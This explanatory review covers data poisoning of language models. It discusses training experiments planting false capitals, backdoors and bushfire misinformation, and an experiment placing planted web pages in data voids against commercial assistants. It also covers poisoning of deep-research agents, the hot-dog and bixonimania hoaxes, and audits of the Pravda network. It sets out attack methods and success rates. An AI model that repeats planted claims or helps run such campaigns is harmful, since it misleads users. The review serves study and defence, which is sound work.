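A correct answer to a direct question is also weak evidence that competing text has protected a fact. With 500 false statements, the smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. But the true city had gone from about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one, before the planted text took effect, to about 1.2 times. These apparently intact facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one.

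Competing text worked well for correcting the models' direct answers. After planting false capitals beside the true ones, Tian and Rizoiu trained the models further on true statements about the same countries, and the true capital then won 163 of 165 comparisons. After the same amount of training on other countries' geography, it won only 14. Similarly, examples of the opposite behaviour removed the German backdoor much faster than unrelated clean text did.

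The remedy failed in the game for models whose earlier training had replaced the true statements with the false ones. These models again gave the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but the program found the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random. Models trained on both versions recovered much better, with 82.7% of games correct. The true statements may have preserved the knowledge behind the answers, but Tian and Rizoiu do not attribute the difference to them alone, because the two experiments also differed in how they assigned the false capitals and in the text they used.

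### The bushfire posts

Real misinformation is rarely one fact in a fixed sentence. In January 2020, posts on Facebook claimed that police in New South Wales, Australia, had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had actually reported various kinds of legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained small Qwen models on text that included 100 passages based on these posts. The passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Three models of each kind then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, most of which did not mention arson. The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on the corrected posts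 and 1 for those trained on neutral text. The three models trained on the false posts varied widely, giving 2, 5 and 8 such answers.

The training text for all the models also included true passages about the other police measures, including the correct meaning of the number 183. This did not prevent models from repeating the arson story. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the number, while others reported 13 or 133 arrests.

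A further test varied the number and the wording separately. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases arrests for arson, 58.3% of answers asserted such arrests. When passages gave the false number but described the charges correctly, no answers did. A page that corrects only the number would therefore not contradict the claim of arson arrests, the more durable part of the story, even though the page looks like competing text.

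The corrected posts did not teach the models how many people faced charges. When Tian and Rizoiu asked, none of the finished models answered 24, even those that had trained on the right figure. The models had learned the general story far more easily than an exact detail.

### Facts too rare to learn

Language models have difficulty learning facts that appear rarely in their training text, and this affects planted and competing text alike. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to the problem, using "long-tail" for the many facts that each appear only rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the explanations researchers have offered since. Each mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards it, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and training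 on other text between mentions can undo them. A model can also reduce its prediction error by guessing what is typical. For example, if asked the occupation of an obscure person from eighteenth-century France, it may do well on average by answering "peasant".

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a threshold below which adding more biographies to the training text had little effect on what a model learned. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training text. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy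 rose from near zero at 30% to about 80% at 40%.

Longer training hardly helped the smaller model. At a share of 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after Gu and colleagues extended its training until it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever reduces its prediction error most. In simplified form, let r be the biographies' share of the training text. Let b be the reduction in error on biographies from giving them one more unit of the model's capacity, and w the reduction on web text from using that unit there instead. The biographies are worth learning only if

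r × b > (1 − r) × w, or r > w/(b + w)

A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns of web text, so w is smaller and the threshold is lower. Below the threshold, training longer on the same mixture doesn't change the inequality, which is why the model learned so little from 3,000 encounters with each biography.

The threshold applies to a whole collection of 1.6 million separate details, all equally frequent, so it doesn't imply that an attacker needs a quarter of the training data. Gu and colleagues could get a model to learn more biographies by dropping some at random, because the remaining ones then appeared more often. An attacker can go further and use all the planted text to repeat a single claim.

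In the long run, each biography appeared about 6 times per billion tokens of the 70-million-parameter model's training text, and the model did not learn it. As a rough comparison, the planted trigger string in the experiments by Souly and colleagues appeared about once per billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model did learn it. That model was almost 200 times as large and had only one simple behaviour to learn.

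In a data void, the threshold can keep a model from learning a lone planted page, but it may also keep the model from learning a dozen accurate ones. The accurate pages would then offer no protection, even though they lower the planted text's share. Larger models should learn more from both. An attacker can respond by writing more pages, but the people who wrote the accurate pages usually don't know they are competing with planted text.

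### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of competing text. Churina and colleagues changed the numbers of true and false passages together. Peng and colleagues compared topics that differ in much more than coverage. Tian and Rizoiu mainly varied the number of false statements while the number of true ones stayed the same.

Two runs, one on each of the two smallest models, came closest to the opposite test by keeping 1,000 false statements per capital and removing the 465 true ones. If competing text protects a fact, removing it should have helped the false capital in the game. Instead, fewer games shifted from the true capital to the false one. The shift was 4.2 percentage points in the smallest model and 1.5 in the next, compared with averages of 8.9 and 3.1 when the true statements were present. But results varied widely between runs, and the direct comparisons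 could not show an increase because the false capital already won all of them with the true statements in place.

A proper test would follow the same plan as the one for trigger strings, with a fixed number of planted documents and a varying number of competing ones. The false claim could concern an invented company, so that no model has any earlier knowledge of it. With 250 planted documents that give one founding year, the runs might look like this:

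| Planted documents | Competing documents | Evidence share |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 1 |
| 250 | 25 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.01 |

Neutral text would make up the difference so that every model trains on the same amount, and the documents would be in random order. If the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found for trigger strings also holds for contested facts, the false year should survive in every row. If the outcome depends instead on each side's share of the evidence, the false year should fade around the middle of the table. A second series could keep the share at 0.5 and raise both sides from 25 documents to 2,500, which would show how many documents a model needs before either side has any effect.

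A separate series of experiments should vary the order of the documents, because developers update models with newer text and an attacker may publish long after the accurate pages went online. The fine-tuning results suggest that 250 planted documents could do far more damage at the end of training than if they were scattered among the accurate ones.

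## New names and made-up terms: one planted page against three assistants

Researchers studying the training route mostly have to train their own models, because they can't choose what goes into a commercial developer's pretraining data. The retrieval route is easier to test directly, since anyone can make up a claim, publish a page about it and ask ChatGPT. Guerra and colleagues tested three commercial assistants this way, using 56 false claims with one page for each. Nobody had written about these exact claims before, so each planted page had an evidence share of 1.

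### From a made-up claim to an answer

Two of the researchers drafted 90 short claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five types of void. The strategic new terms included "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly places where sensors and tracking are switched off. The outdated terms included "heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, which the researchers redefined as a kind of emotional-security claim for pregnant women. One fragmented concept was "dual-proof login", used for two-factor authentication. One problematic query was why governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside. For breaking news, the researchers added a false detail to a real, harmless recent event.

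The other researchers discarded claims that might hurt someone or that didn't fit their type. They also asked ChatGPT about each claim and generally kept it only if ChatGPT searched the web and found little or nothing, which left 56 claims. They did this check only with ChatGPT. The other two assistants may search differently and could have found more about some of the claims.

One of the breaking-news claims was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Guerra and colleagues had ChatGPT write a professional-looking article that explained the colour by citing an invented "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" and an invented Professor Benji Nato, who had supposedly found that red stands out best in humid haze. Any assistant that mentioned the study or the professor must have drawn on the planted page. The researchers asked each assistant why so many small aircraft at the show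 were red, once neutrally, once with excitement and once with scepticism. Six of the nine answers cited the page as a source for what they said, two linked to it without using its content, and one left it out.

The assistants were ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonar Pro, a search-based model from Perplexity. Guerra and colleagues analysed answers collected 25 days after they published the pages, once at least 80% of the voids had given the same result on two successive runs. With 56 voids, three assistants and three tones, they had 504 answers. The whole study cost 1,080 dollars.

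An attack counted as successful if the planted content or a link to it appeared anywhere in the answer. This happened in 156 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page, 5 used its content without a citation and 7 only listed the link. Before the pages went online, ChatGPT had answered questions about 23 of the claims, denying 17 and connecting the other 6 to something real.

### The site mattered more than the wording

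Guerra and colleagues put 20 of the pages on an established site, whose domain was more than six years old and already crawled automatically by Google. They put another 21 on new sites and asked Google to index those pages. They also put the last 15 on new sites, but left search engines to find them without a request.

The established site succeeded in 56% of answers, and the new sites submitted to Google succeeded in 29%. The 15 pages that were not submitted appeared in no answers, and excluding them raises the overall success rate from 31% to 42.3%. Many of them were probably still missing from the search indexes after 25 days, so they provide little evidence of how an assistant treats an obscure page once it finds one. They do show that a lack of other pages on a subject doesn't help an attacker if the assistant can't find the planted page.

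Guerra and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate the effects of the site, the type of void and the other factors. An attack that succeeds with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 for a factor means that the factor doubles those odds. Each ratio here compares one type of void with the average of all five, holding the other factors constant. The success rates below come from adding up the published results for each void.

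| Type of void | Voids | Successful answers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

If a void has a one-in-three chance of success, its odds are 0.5. Multiplying those odds by 3.57 raises the chance to about 64%, and multiplying them by 0.29 lowers it to about 13%. Only these two types, breaking news and problematic queries, differed reliably from the average.

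Planted pages about breaking news did better than those about made-up terms, even though the news events had genuine coverage and nobody else had ever used the terms. The lack of other text therefore did not decide the outcome alone. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the news pages benefited from being recent and naming a real event, and that loaded questions may set off an assistant's safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

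Results also varied a lot among the problematic queries. A claim that companies optimise their marketing budgets using "team-excitement ratings" succeeded in eight of nine answers, while the 5G claim failed in all nine, although both pages were on the established site. One possible reason is that debunkers have written a great deal about other 5G conspiracy theories, so an assistant can find competing text that nearly fits, whereas the marketing claim is too mundane to have attracted any.

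The wording of the page made no detectable difference. This is surprising because there is a trade, called generative engine optimization, in writing pages that assistants will cite. Guerra and colleagues had run a preliminary experiment on questions whose answers are hard to find. In it, ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages with accurate technical terms (odds ratio 2.26) or statistics (2.11), and less likely to retrieve fluently written ones (0.67). They built five promising features into 46 of the planted pages and left them out of the other 10. The pages with the features did no better (odds ratio 0.91).

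This fits the idea of a void quite well, because good wording helps a page compete with other pages, and a page in a void has hardly any competition. However, the comparison group had only 10 pages, so the study could rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

### Three assistants with nearly the same average

Overall, the attack succeeded about equally often against all three assistants, in 56 of 168 answers from Gemini and 50 of 168 from each of the other two. Guerra and colleagues found no significant effect of the choice of assistant (p = 0.35) and concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching. But the results differ greatly when split by site.

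| Assistant | Established site (20 voids) | New sites submitted to Google (21 voids) | All 56 voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78.3% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 29.8% |
| ChatGPT | 38.4% | 42.9% | 29.8% |

The odds of success were nearly six times as high for Gemini as for ChatGPT on the established site, but less than a quarter as high on the new sites. These opposite differences almost cancel out in the average.

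The regression could not pick this up because of how it combines the factors. In simplified form, it assumes

log(p/(1 − p)) = baseline + type + site + wording + assistant + tone + subject area + void

where each word stands for a number that the regression estimates, and the last one allows some voids to be easier to exploit than others. Gemini gets a single number, which has to apply equally to established and new sites. If Gemini is more vulnerable on one and less vulnerable on the other, the best single number is close to zero. An extra term for each combination of assistant and site would have captured the difference, but the model did not include one. So "no significant effect" means that the three assistants were about equally vulnerable on average over the sites in this study, and it's compatible with their treating a particular page very differently.

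The comparison between assistants is fair because all three got the same questions about the same pages, but the comparison between sites is weaker because each site hosted different claims. Each group also had only about 20 voids, and the three questions about each void were nearly identical, so 60 answers carry less information than 60 independent tests. Guerra and colleagues did not test whether the reversal could be due to chance.

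It is also unclear why Gemini missed the new sites. Gemini uses Google Search, and Google indexed the pages on both kinds of site within 48 hours, so slow indexing does not seem to be the reason. Perhaps Google ranks an unknown domain too low for Gemini to fetch it, while ChatGPT's search is less strict about a site's age. Guerra and colleagues saw some overlap between ChatGPT's results and Google's, but could not work out which search service ChatGPT uses.

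An attacker with one page could therefore partly control which assistant repeats the claim by choosing which site to post it on. This doesn't help users much, because they would need to know where the planted page is before choosing an assistant.

### Did the same page reach all three?

To mislead several developers' assistants at once, a campaign needs the same planted page to work on each of them. Similar average success rates don't show that it does, because three assistants could each repeat 30% of the planted claims without all three repeating any of the same ones.

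Guerra and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by void and assistant, but their appendix gives the number of successes for each void out of nine trials, which covered three assistants in three tones. A void with seven or more successes failed at most twice, so in at least one tone all three assistants must have picked up the page.

Nine voids had seven or more successes, enough to show that the page reached all three assistants. They include the red aircraft, the marketing claim, a fictional hair tool that cures headaches, and a "Mandate Skew Index" that supposedly measures the gap between a party's votes and its power. Excluding answers that only listed the link reduces the nine to seven. In another 16 voids, which had three to six successes each, the page may or may not have reached every assistant. The same page therefore reached all three in between 9 and 25 (22% to 61%) of the 41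 voids whose pages search engines could readily find.

The overlap is probably more than a coincidence. Those 41 voids, each with three tones, make 123 questions that all three assistants answered. If planted content had appeared in each assistant's answers independently, the rates in the table would predict about 10 or 11 questions with planted content in all three answers. The appendix implies at least 16. Some claims were evidently easier to plant in all three assistants, which agrees with the regression, where differences between voids accounted for nearly 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

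In eight of the 41 voids, the planted page failed on every assistant. In another eight, it succeeded only once or twice, too few times to have reached all three. A campaign that relied on one page per claim would have affected all three assistants in some voids, but only some or none of them in many others. Several pages per claim might work better, but the study didn't test that.

### Warnings in the answers

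Guerra and colleagues checked whether the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page also warned the reader not to trust the claim. They counted any hedge near the claim, such as a remark that no other source confirmed it. Forty answers included a hedge, and the other 109 (73.2%) did not. Those 109 make up about 22% of all 504 answers, which is a better estimate of how often a user would have been misled than the headline figure of 31%.

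The assistants differed in how often they gave warnings. ChatGPT added a warning to 33% of the answers that cited or used a planted page, Sonar Pro to 31% and Gemini to 18%. Neutral questions drew the fewest warnings, and Gemini gave only one in 18 such answers to them. Sceptical questions raised the share to 54% for ChatGPT and 29% for Gemini. Scepticism had less effect on whether planted content appeared, which it did in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones.

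Claims about breaking news had the highest success rate, but they also drew warnings more often than average. Outdated terms, such as "heart balm actions", drew the fewest warnings, perhaps because they are real and the assistant can find older pages that use them. A reader who looked one up would also find that it exists.

### Users who already know the term

Every test question contained the planted term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed somebody had already told the user about it, and did not study how an attacker would arrange that. The attack works better the more of the planted vocabulary a user picks up. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%.

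The study also doesn't properly compare voids with subjects that have plenty of competing text, so it cannot show that voids are more vulnerable. The closest it comes is a single breaking-news claim, about an acrylic-nail company, that used the heavily covered Epstein case as its event. The claim succeeded in one of nine answers. Guerra and colleagues treat this result as an anecdote, and the claim was absurd enough to fail even without competing text.

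Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied subjects that many people write about, such as restaurants, investments and antivirus software. They tested open deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. These agents often retrieve the same few Reddit threads or other public pages for related questions. The researchers added as few as 13 words to one of these pages, using simulated search results so that nobody else would see the change. When the search returned the altered text, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the name it promoted. In a test with complete Reddit threads, the rate was still 30–53%, although the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread.

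Planted text can therefore reach answers through retrieval even on subjects that people have written a great deal about. But the attacker in these tests was adding to a page that already ranked highly in search engines, whereas Guerra and colleagues needed only a page of their own. The goal was also easier. In one example, an agent recommended "Sol Azteca", a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, alongside several real ones. The planted text didn't have to displace any of them, and because the restaurant was made up, there were no other pages about it to contradict the planted text. In a sense, this was a data void inside the well-covered subject of Austin restaurants.

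### The hot-dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tried a similar attack in public. He published an article on his personal website about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs, cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place, and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's figures showed no search interest in the subject.

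Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have identified the page as a joke, or it may never have retrieved it. The other assistants sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, but they seemed to treat it more seriously after Germain added a line saying it was not satire.

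Germain's story about the experiment brought press coverage, which changed the assistants' answers unevenly. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) describes an answer in which Gemini still referred to the article but called it "lighthearted" and "satirical". Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page that named her as the winner of a later contest in Paris. Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the assistant she was trying to influence still named him as champion, though he couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT.

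Germain thought his lead came partly from the BBC story and some blog posts, which repeated his claim while explaining that it was false. Nothing had been written on the subject when he published his page, but by the time hers appeared there was some text about it, and most of that linked hot dogs with Germain. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that a debunking can compete with a rival's false claim and still leave the original one in circulation.

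Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly brilliant with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. This second hoax had presumably attracted much less coverage, so there was less text to correct it. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

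### Bixonimania

The invented eye disease "bixonimania" lasted much longer. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up in early 2024 to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models. The disease supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of screens. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and then published two preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked.

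She also made the hoax easy to spot. As she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the main author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", the text states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim that bixonimania is a real condition. The Greek newspaper article *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (To Vima, 2026) reports that Copilot called it interesting and relatively rare on 13 April 2024. Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and ChatGPT told users with sore eyelids that they might have it.

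The first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, almost two weeks after Copilot's answer. If both dates are right, the blog posts alone were enough to produce that answer. The timing also makes retrieval much more likely than training as the source of at least the early answers, since a few weeks was probably too short to train and release a new model. Osmanovic Thunström had chosen her method with Common Crawl and training data in mind, but her first results probably showed the effect of web search.

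An assistant can also improvise a meaning for an unfamiliar word without finding a page about it. Of the 23 answers that Guerra and colleagues collected before their pages went online, three contained claims without a source. An answer to "what is bixonimania?" therefore doesn't by itself show that the assistant drew on the planted text. But Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing only the symptoms. The assistants first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned her screen time, they eventually suggested bixonimania. They could hardly have guessed a made-up name, so this answer must have come from the planted text or from something that repeated it.

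So a planted term can also reach someone who has never heard of it, though in this case only after a long exchange. Guerra and colleagues excluded such questions from their study, so their figures don't measure how often this happens.

The hoax then gained unplanned support when researchers cited one of the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper, which the journal later retracted, made assistants treat the condition as more credible. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted in Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, said that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing. The preprints may therefore have influenced assistants more than their number suggests.

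Some answers were still wrong two years after the first blog posts. In March 2026, Perplexity described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. After the story spread through the press in April, Straight Arrow News found Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT no longer brought up the disease. OpenAI said its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones, and Google said the wrong answers had come from older models.

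Better models may well be part of the reason, but bixonimania was also no longer a data void. The preprints were offline by then, and a search for the term returned many news stories about the made-up disease.

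## Breaking and local news: the Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

Many small news stories are never reported again, so the data voids they create can last. Guerra and colleagues published one page per claim, and their planted pages worked best on breaking news. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes thousands of articles a day. Researchers disagree about how much it has affected AI assistants.

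### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first described the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have names, such as Kherson-News.ru, that make them look like local papers for Ukrainian towns and regions. Most of the others are aimed at a particular country, and a few cover a theme such as NATO or Donald Trump.

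The sites only republish articles and posts from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, translated by software. On the site for Taiwan, the BRICS group of countries became "BRIKS", after the Russian spelling.

NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 is an estimate based on 48 hours of output in early 2025. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. The group counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in those 48 hours, then scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. One site, in Serbian, supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. The group also mentions a site outside the sample, aimed at the United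 States, that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding that site to the sample gives about 9 million.

The network's output is very large by any of these estimates, but much of it is the same articles copied from site to site. A developer who removes duplicates from the training data would keep far fewer articles.

Hardly anyone reads the network. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites had eight subscribers or fewer.

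### The case that language models are the target

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was software, such as search engine crawlers and the programs that collect training text. It called the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). It argued that anyone who wanted human readers would have made the sites usable. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text and scrolling often fails, whereas the Russian state broadcaster RT runs polished sites. Viginum had also found that the network's operators optimised its pages for search engines.

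This evidence is circumstantial. A low-budget automated operation would also produce ugly sites, and publishers optimised pages for search engines long before language models existed. The group itself named two other possible motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and Wikipedia editors come across their material, or to make claims seem familiar by repeating them on apparently separate sites.

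The American Sunlight Project also said that the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT, and a footnote in the project's own report gives early 2022. The earlier dates may refer to older parts of the operation.

John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist known for sites other than the Pravda network's, has given the clearest statement of intent. He told a meeting in Moscow, where he lives, in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He has also said that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025). It is unclear what that percentage could mean, and he has an interest in sounding successful.

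The network's articles count as planted text only if somebody published them to change AI models' output. But an assistant can repeat an article whatever its publisher intended, so researchers can measure the effect without knowing the motive.

### NewsGuard's audit

For a report by Sadeghi and Blachez published on 6 March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten assistants on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was a request for details that assumed the claim was true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to get the assistant to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

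NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt. A third of the prompts were malign, so they could account for a large part of the false answers, but NewsGuard's examples show that ordinary questions also produced some. When asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten assistants repeated the claim, which came from a staged video. When asked why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's social media platform, Truth Social, six repeated the claim that he had.

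The 33% also doesn't measure the network's own influence. Only 56 answers linked to one of its false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim contained no such link. Two of the assistants never cite sources, and some of their answers may have drawn on the network without showing it. But the network only copies claims, so they were also available elsewhere.

The links show that assistants retrieved the network's pages, but not that any developer had trained a model on them. One assistant attributed the effigy story to a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. It must have found this article by searching, because NewsGuard published its audit only two weeks later.

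Other organisations nevertheless described the result as a training problem. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's content ends up in the training data of major assistants, then gives NewsGuard's figure. The term "LLM grooming" adds to the confusion because it is used in different ways. The American Sunlight Project was mainly worried about training data, whereas Sadeghi, now at the company Alethea, defines grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

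### A second audit finds 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and from Bern. They asked each assistant every question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five closely followed obscure stories that the researchers had found only in pro-Kremlin sources.

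| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 151 (about 34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits disagree much more about false answers than about links. Leaving out the three questions on well-known claims, which never produced a link, raises the second audit's link rate to 34 of 320, or nearly 11%. The audits therefore roughly agree on how often the network appeared as a source in response to questions about the kind of story it spreads.

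The wording of the questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and requested a yes or no followed by an explanation. Alyukov and colleagues used no leading or malign prompts.

The two teams also scored cautious answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for mixing false answers with answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do put debunks in a separate category, but count a claim as misinformation even if the assistant repeats it with a caution. In the second audit, 20 of the answers that linked to the network were ones where the assistant called the claim unverified or presented conflicting reports, and the researchers did not count these as support. Counting all 20 as false would raise their rate from 5% to about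 10%. There may have been more such answers among those without a link.

NewsGuard also tested six assistants that the second audit left out. It did not report how each assistant performed, so nobody can check whether the four in both audits did better than the other six. It did not publish its full list of prompts either, whereas Alyukov and colleagues published all of theirs.

The second audit took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's results made headlines. By then, developers could have blocked the network's sites, and the coverage had supplied competing text about the claims NewsGuard tested. In April, none of the 32 answers to the Truth Social question linked to the network. That November, when a researcher at UTS asked ChatGPT and Copilot about Truth Social and the effigy, both called the stories false and referred her to fact-checkers.

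### Where the links appeared

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the links were a symptom of data voids and gave little support to the grooming theory. The best evidence for the role of data voids is in their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), which lists the links by question. Four questions were about American laboratories supposedly developing biological weapons. Two of them concerned Ukraine, where the story is famous and journalists have debunked it many times. Neither produced links to the network, though one was about an obscure version, with details from a Pravda article, in which the CIA built two dozen laboratories. The other two concerned Armenia, where the story is much less known, and Copilot linked to the network in 12 of its 16 answers to them.

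This comes close to a test of the effect of competing text, because the accusation stays almost the same and mainly the country changes. It also suggests that copying the network's wording is not enough to bring up its pages when much else has been written on the subject.

But the evidence rests on very few cases. All 34 links came from five combinations of a question and an assistant, four involving Copilot and one involving Grok. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the network. The researchers' statistical model treats the 416 answers as separate observations, although an assistant usually did much the same thing each time it got the same question. With 13 questions and four assistants there are 52 combinations, 12 of which involve a well-known claim. If the five with links had fallen at random among the 52, the chance that none would involve a well-known claim is

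(40/52) × (39/51) × (38/50) × (37/49) × (36/48) ≈ 0.25

A pattern that chance produces one time in four is weak support for a general rule. The researchers also inferred the data voids from the kind of claim, without counting how many other pages covered each story. The combination involving Grok doesn't fit the data-void explanation very well, because it concerned the burned effigy, which NewsGuard described as widely debunked.

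The false answers need a separate explanation, because only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of them and never linked to the network. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made up its answers. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely, since several assistants supported the same claims and none produced fake web addresses, but they did not test this.

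### Can it be both a gap and manipulation?

The study's title presents grooming and data voids as alternatives. The researchers reasoned that if grooming had worked, links to the network would have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions. That would follow if volume alone determined what assistants retrieve. But if planted text works best where little else is written, a deliberate campaign would also produce links mainly on obscure questions, which is the pattern the researchers found.

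They accept that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids, but doubt this is one, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting but a much weaker one against manipulation in general, since a network that republishes thousands of stories a day will fill many voids without anyone choosing them.

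Sometimes the people spreading a story also create the void. Sadeghi (2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen in *AI and Data Voids*, written while she was at NewsGuard and four months before the second audit came out. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot of that name had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had several employees called Jepp Hansen, but no such instructor. The name had previously been associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish immigrant to the United States, so a search for the pilot would find little apart from the false story. Meta's and You.com's assistants both repeated it.

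NewsGuard therefore didn't regard data voids as a rival explanation, and its co-chief executive published a commentary called *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi's article also includes a contrasting result from a well-covered subject, the massacre of civilians in Bucha. All the leading assistants NewsGuard asked about it, except China's DeepSeek, correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

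Fake local newspapers exploit a different gap. In NewsGuard's first audit, in mid-2024, ten assistants repeated claims from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 in about 32% of answers. They failed to recognise that the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" were propaganda sites. A Flagstaff resident might know that the town has no such paper, but an assistant has to learn this from other text. Some of the operation's stories are also local, such as the claims that Zelensky used stolen Western aid to buy a particular villa in Tuscany or a casino hotel in Cyprus.

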